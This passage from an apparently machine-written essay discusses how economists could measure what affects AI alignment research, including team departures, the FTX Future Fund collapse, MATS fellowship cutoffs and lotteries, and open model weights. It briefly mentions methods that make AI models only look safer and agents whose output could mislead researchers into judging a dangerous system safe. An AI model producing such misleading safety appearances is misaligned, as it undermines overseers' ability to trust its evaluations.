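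All these figures hold only if the economist knows exactly what would have happened without the departure. If the prediction of 40 papers is as noisy as the count, the smallest detectable change for one team rises from 44% to 63%. Watching the team for ten years would lower the 44% to 28%, but the team would probably go through other upheavals in that time. Counting each member of the team separately would not help much either, because they share papers, managers and the same event.

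A study of Superalignment alone, or of the founding of Anthropic alone, could therefore detect a collapse in output but not an effect of ordinary size. Finding no significant change would be almost no evidence that the departures didn't matter.

### A study of many departures

A better study would cover dozens of departures, mostly by people who never made the news. An economist could identify them from changes in the affiliations that authors list on their papers, then check the dates against announcements and professional profiles, as participants in the discussion of Amodei's departure did. The study should record each person's stated reason at the time and where they went. It could then separate researchers who left alignment from those who moved to another alignment group, because only the first group could show what the field loses when someone stops working on alignment.

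The most credible evidence would come from people who had to move because their whole team closed. A study could compare them with similar people at the same company whose teams survived, which would remove the effects of companywide changes such as a new publication policy. The comparison could still mislead if the company closed the team because its subject was already in decline, so the study would need evidence that it wasn't.

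The economist would use the text of each departing researcher's earlier work to define a subfield around that person, as Azoulay and colleagues did for star scientists who died. Subfields around similar researchers who stayed would form the comparison group. The study could then track collaborators, other incumbents and entrants separately, and check whether the affected and comparison subfields were already diverging in the years before each departure. It would have to exclude comparison subfields that overlap with the affected ones, and there may be many of these in such a small field.

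The texts should include more than papers. Many alignment researchers publish their findings mainly or first on the forum LessWrong. Transformer describes a 2023 post there by the AI professor David Krueger on why some of them avoid academic venues. Their reasons included being too busy and already working with everyone they wanted to reach. If a researcher leaves a university for a group with these habits, a count of papers would show a loss even if they shared more results than before.

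Studies should also measure outcomes other than publications. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that several declarations on research assessment had argued for rewarding replications, shared materials and review work long before AI began to write papers. In alignment, studies could also use system cards, in which companies describe how they tested a new model and what safeguards they added. An economist could list the methods that each researcher introduced before leaving, then record when each company first reported using them. Methods from comparable researchers who stayed would show how quickly companies usually adopt such work. Ideally, the economist would count only companies where the researcher never worked, since people often take their methods to a new job.

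Adoption by companies is a closer measure of practical influence than citations are, but detecting a change in it takes a lot of data. Suppose companies normally adopt 30% of methods within three years, and a departure lowers this to 20%. A study would need about 290 methods from researchers who left and as many from those who stayed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies also decide what to disclose, and system cards became common only around 2023, too late to provide a baseline for the departures of 2020.

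Wide adoption of a method also doesn't show that it makes AI safer, so an estimate of a large influence would leave open whether the influence was good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that researchers cannot directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned and have to rely on proxies. A method could spread to every company because it makes models look safer or because it makes them more useful. *What just happened?* argues that human feedback spread for the second reason.

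### When AI does part of the research

AI is changing how much researchers publish, which makes comparisons over long periods harder. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites evidence that authors who appear to use language models post between 36% and 60% more preprints a month, depending on the preprint server. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) found that authors who adopted language models in 2023 published 17% to 25% more a month in early 2024 than in early 2022, though other changes between those years may explain some of the increase.

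Gains in output from AI would not bias a difference-in-differences estimate if every team gained equally. But companies can give their staff stronger models and more computing power than a nonprofit can afford. If AI raises output at one company by 20% while a departure lowers it by 8%, output rises by about 10%, since 1.2 × 0.92 is 1.104. A comparison with a team that has no such tools would then make the departure appear to have increased research.

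Past replacement times may be a poor guide for the same reason. Suppose that in 2021 a rival group would have needed 18 months to develop a departed researcher's method, including 15 months of writing code and running experiments. If AI agents can now do that part in one month, the replacement time falls to four months. The other three months, spent choosing the problem and judging the results, may not shrink, and they may grow if agents produce more results than people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that researchers who rely on agents could wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive them. A researcher who is good at spotting such mistakes could become harder to replace while one who mainly runs experiments becomes easier, and data from 2020 or 2024 would not show either change.

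## Funding shocks, admission cutoffs and model access in alignment research

Events that change funding, training or access to AI models make stronger natural experiments than departures from alignment teams. People usually leave a team for a reason, and there are few teams to compare, while these events affect more people and don't depend on one person's decision to leave. Researchers can use the sudden loss of a funder to estimate how money affects a group's output, an admission cutoff to estimate how a fellowship affects careers, and the release of a model or tool to estimate how access affects research on a topic.

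These designs estimate average effects over many people or groups, and they measure papers and jobs rather than safety, so none of them can show how much safer any one group has made AI systems.

### The money that FTX promised

The charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

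The collapse had nothing to do with the quality of the grantees' research, and few of them could have planned for it. An economist could compare groups by their exposure, meaning the share of their budget that the fund had promised but not paid. The regression would resemble the one for American mathematicians, where exposure was also a matter of degree:

expected papers = exp(γ(group) + δ(year) + θ × (after the collapse) × (unpaid share of budget)).

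If θ were −0.5, a group that had expected 40% of its budget from the fund would publish 18% less than it otherwise would have, since exp(−0.5 × 0.4) is about 0.82.

Data on the Future Fund's grants are scattered. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) lists 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI. These are amounts the fund had agreed to give, and no public record seems to show how much it paid. The FTX bankruptcy estate should have the payment records, and research groups know their own budgets. Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety, has some of the missing figures because it asked affected grantees how much the fund had promised them and how much was still unpaid.

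### Clawbacks and replacement money

Grantees could also lose money that the fund had already paid, because the estate could try to recover it for FTX's creditors. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes a court-appointed examiner's finding that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without litigation. That figure covers donations from the whole FTX group, many of which had nothing to do with AI. According to *habryka's quick takes*, the charity Effective Ventures US agreed to repay all $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022. BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risks, also returned all its FTX funds.

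Other groups did not know for a long time whether they could keep their grants. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that in October 2023 the FTX estate was still seeking information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. The estate had until November 2024 to file claims, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Molly White, who writes about cryptocurrency, reports that it filed over thirty lawsuits within a few days that month, several of them against political committees and non-profits. A group with a fully paid grant might therefore have put off hiring for two years. A study that measured only unpaid grants would count this group as unaffected, so studies should separately estimate the effect of grants that were paid but might be reclaimed.

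Some grantees found other funding. Open Philanthropy invited affected groups to apply but did not guarantee support, and it expected to reject some of them, possibly a sizeable fraction, because its standards were rising. It gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions. Total replacement funding was larger, since Open Philanthropy recorded its grants to affected organisations separately.

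As with rejected NIH applicants, some groups found replacement money, so losing one funder had a smaller effect than losing the money would have had. Comparing groups that found a replacement with groups that didn't would be misleading, because Open Philanthropy chose the applicants it thought most cost-effective. An economist could instead use the promised but unpaid share as an instrument for the money each group actually lost. The instrument would be valid only if the collapse affected output through money alone, not through legal worries or damage to a group's reputation.

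### ChatGPT and the other funders

The main threat to such a study is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The release brought attention, money and new researchers to the whole field of alignment research. Simply comparing the field before and after November 2022 would mostly measure that surge, so only differences between groups more and less exposed to FTX's collapse are informative.

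Even those differences could mislead if ChatGPT helped some groups more than others. The Future Fund supported many newcomers, including more than 20 students doing summer research, mostly on AI safety. Newcomers may have found it easier than established groups to switch to studying chatbots. Suppose ChatGPT raised the output of exposed groups by 20% and that of other groups by 5%, while the loss of FTX money cut the exposed groups' output by 10%. The exposed groups' output would then grow by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), and losing the money would appear to have raised it by about 3%. Comparing groups of similar age that worked on the same topics before the collapse would reduce this problem.

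The less exposed groups had funding troubles too. Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, and that it paused most new funding for work on the long-term future after FTX collapsed. If groups that relied on Open Philanthropy also had to cut back, comparing against them would understate the harm from losing FTX money. But the shortage may have been milder than the fall in assets suggests, because Open Philanthropy's total grants rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022.

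A study of groups would also be small, because some of the 76 AI grants went to individuals and many new projects had no earlier output to establish a trend from. A study of individuals might work better. By June 2022, the fund had approved over 30 grants for training and career changes, worth between $1,450 and $175,000 each. An economist could compare people whose money arrived before the collapse with people who were approved at about the same time but were still waiting for theirs. Both groups had convinced the same funder, so they should be more alike than grantees and non-grantees. The comparison would still need to adjust for grant size, since the fund may have paid large grants in instalments.

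The closure of a fund isn't always a useful shock. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported many small AI safety projects, decided in 2026 to step back. But EA Funds launched a Transformative AI Fund with much the same scope, and some of the old managers planned to continue making grants elsewhere. Applicants may hardly notice the difference, and if so, a small estimated effect would be weak evidence about whether funding matters.

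### Who gets into an alignment fellowship

Fellowships offer a larger pool of people to study. MATS, one of the best known, pairs about 120 fellows at a time with experienced AI safety researchers. Its summer 2026 programme had 2,203 applicants, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. It offered places to 126 of them (5.7%) and waitlisted another 63.

The published evidence on what fellowships achieve comes mostly from surveys of former fellows. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. Only 46% of alumni responded, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no nonrespondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. The survey also asked about the counterfactual, and 78% said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But 30%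 would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

The survey had no comparison group, which is normal for the field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or similar people. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had made several detailed evaluations of MATS but never published them.

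Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity using the scores and contact details that programmes already have for applicants. The main outcome would be whether an applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which is often visible on public profiles. Programmes would also have to record rejected applicants' publications, whereas the tracker described in MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers only fellows. Rejected applicants might have to consent to this use of their data.

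### Finding a usable cutoff

MATS's procedure shows why a usable cutoff can be hard to find. In 2026, a language model graded applications, and a composite of its grades decided most of who advanced to review by mentors. In the empirical track, the largest one, the formula was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

In MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced by the normal route averaged 0.06 on this score, while 892 applicants who did not advance averaged 1.78. If the score had decided who advanced, everyone who advanced would have scored higher than everyone who didn't. Some other rule or an error in the data must explain these averages, and an economist would have to find out which before using the cutoff.

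Clearing this stage also doesn't guarantee a place. Among the applicants who reached them, mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth highly enough for an offer or the waiting list, compared with 7% of the second tenth, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. These figures, from the table in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, contradict MATS's conclusion that low scorers in this group have almost no chance.

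A better comparison is between the last applicant a mentor offers a place and the first the same mentor leaves on the waiting list. As with the NIH's review panels, an applicant who narrowly misses with one mentor might have succeeded with another. The main threat to this comparison is that mentors can tell which of the two is better. Selection does seem noisy. MATS (2026) found that, in three earlier cohorts, application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. But mentors also use interviews and work tests, so their rankings may be more informative than the applications.

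The same analysis found that a coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them. The test is still a doubtful instrument for admission, because coding skill can also help someone get a job in AI safety directly. The lack of a link with ratings is also hard to interpret, because people who got in with poor coding scores probably had other strengths.

If about half of the applicants near the line would work in AI safety anyway, comparing one cohort's 126 people who received offers with the 63 on its waiting list could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more. Five cohorts of that size would lower this threshold to about 10 points. Effects that large are possible. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* compared fellows with finalists among more than 2,000 applicants to four American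 programmes. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job the following year. The finalists had similar motivation, but fellowships were not assigned at random.

Grant applications have similar problems. The Future Fund received over 1,700 applications in its 2022 open call and funded 69. Its first reviewers gave 20% of the applications at least 6 out of 10. It funded 18% of these, and about 1% of those that scored at least 4 but less than 6. Later reviewers still rejected most of the applications that scored 6 or more, so 6 was not a funding cutoff. The collapse of FTX would also complicate a study of these applicants, since some winners may never have received all their money.

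### Rejected applicants who find another way in

Many rejected applicants keep trying. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is by a researcher who got into MATS after being rejected by several other fellowships. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* urges programmes to help the people they turn down find other routes. The more successfully programmes do this, the smaller the difference between admitted and rejected applicants will be.

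Suppose that 60% of people who complete any fellowship go on to work in AI safety, and that 40% of the same people would do so without one. Everyone who barely gets into a programme attends it, and 40% of those who barely miss attend a similar programme elsewhere. The share of near-misses who end up in AI safety is then

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%.

The two groups differ by 12 percentage points, although a fellowship raises a person's chances by 20 points. Dividing the 12 points by the 60-point difference in attendance gives the full 20, provided the other programmes are equally good. The 12-point figure is the effect of getting into this programme when alternatives exist, while the 20-point figure is the effect of doing a fellowship at all.

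Neither figure measures how much the field grows. A fellow may get a research job that a near-miss applicant would otherwise have taken, in which case the field gains nobody. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied. The answers would also help to measure the time employers may save by using a fellowship as a sign of quality, a benefit that career outcomes miss.

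A cutoff study may also miss the people who matter most to a programme. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, replied to Thomas-Walters that its courses are mainly for the best three participants, who often seem to achieve more than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and a cutoff study cannot settle the disagreement.

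### A lottery for the last places

A lottery among borderline applicants would remove the worry that mentors had picked the better ones. Kidd objects that AI may advance so quickly that every cohort counts, that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

A small lottery could meet the second objection. Each mentor would fill all but the last place as usual, then name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and a random draw would decide who gets the place. If the mentor can't tell which applicant is better, the programme can expect to lose almost nothing by choosing at random. The delay is a drawback, but programmes could compare past applicants near the cutoff while the lottery runs.

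With 50 such pairs in a cohort, a study could reliably detect an effect of about 28 percentage points on the chance of working in AI safety, or about 14 points after four cohorts. It should compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, including losers who later got in elsewhere, because removing them would make the groups differ again. Some people think it is unfair for a good applicant to lose by chance. Telling applicants about the lottery in advance would help. So would giving losers a certificate showing that they had met the standard, an idea raised in the discussion of Thomas-Walters's proposal.

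Funders could do the same with grants they find hard to rank. The Future Fund had already assigned people partly at random to two roles. It gave more than 100 people budgets to award grants on its behalf and let more than 50 others recommend grants without a budget. If the list of random assignments survives, an economist could test whether giving someone a budget led to more new projects among the people they knew. This would measure the effect of letting more people decide, not the effect of money on a grantee's research. The estimate would also be imprecise, since over half of the people with budgets had made no grants by June.

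### Access to a model's internals

Interpretability researchers usually need a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Many companies let outsiders see only a model's answers, which is often enough to test whether it gives dangerous advice. When Meta made the weights of its Llama 2 models available to download in July 2023, it therefore made more new research possible for outside interpretability researchers than for outside testers.

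An economist could compare topics that need a model's internals with topics that don't, much as Murray and colleagues compared two kinds of engineered mice. Most of the data are public. Papers and forum posts are dated and usually name the models used, and sites that host weights have download figures. The economist should classify topics using papers from before the weights were released, so that the classification doesn't depend on what researchers did afterwards.

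In an invented example, researchers publish 100 papers on topics that need access to model internals in the year before a model's release and 160 in the year after. Papers on comparison topics rise from 200 to 280, or 40%. At that rate, the first group would have grown to 140 papers without the release, so the release added 20. If 60 of the 160 papers used the new model, about 40 of them would probably have appeared anyway using an older one. Counting all 60 would therefore make the release's effect look three times as large as it was.

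The chief threat is that interpretability may have been growing faster for other reasons. Researchers inside AI companies could help to test this, because they can already study the internals of their own employer's models. Suppose papers by outsiders rise by 50% on topics that need internals and by 30% on other topics, while papers by company researchers rise by 35% and 25%. The estimate is

(50 − 30) − (35 − 25) = 10 percentage points.

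The second bracket removes the growth in interpretability research among people who already had access. But if companies tightened their rules on publishing interpretability research at the same time, the estimate would be too large.

Researchers may also switch topics, as outside security researchers did after Project Glasswing. If releasing model weights draws people into interpretability from the comparison topics, the estimate will count each switch twice, once as a gain for interpretability and once as a loss for the comparison topics. Tracking each researcher's total output would help show whether the field had grown or researchers had only changed topics.

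The same approach works for tools. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of ready-made interpretability tools for its Gemma 2 models. An economist could compare interpretability research on those models with research on other open models of similar size. Here too, some of any increase in work on Gemma 2 would probably come from researchers who would otherwise have studied the other models.

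Withdrawals of models would give evidence about the effects of losing access. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users only a few days' notice that it would end access to Codex, its models for writing code, but kept them available to researchers after complaints. If a company carried out such a plan, an economist could compare projects that had relied on the model with similar projects that had used others. But companies often withdraw a model because they have a better one to offer, so the change might do researchers little harm or even help them. Researchers who needed the exact model to repeat an earlier experiment would lose the most, and that loss would barely show up in a count of new papers.

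As with the engineered mice, the value of having the weights or the tool can be much greater than the difference its maker made, because another company might soon have released something similar.
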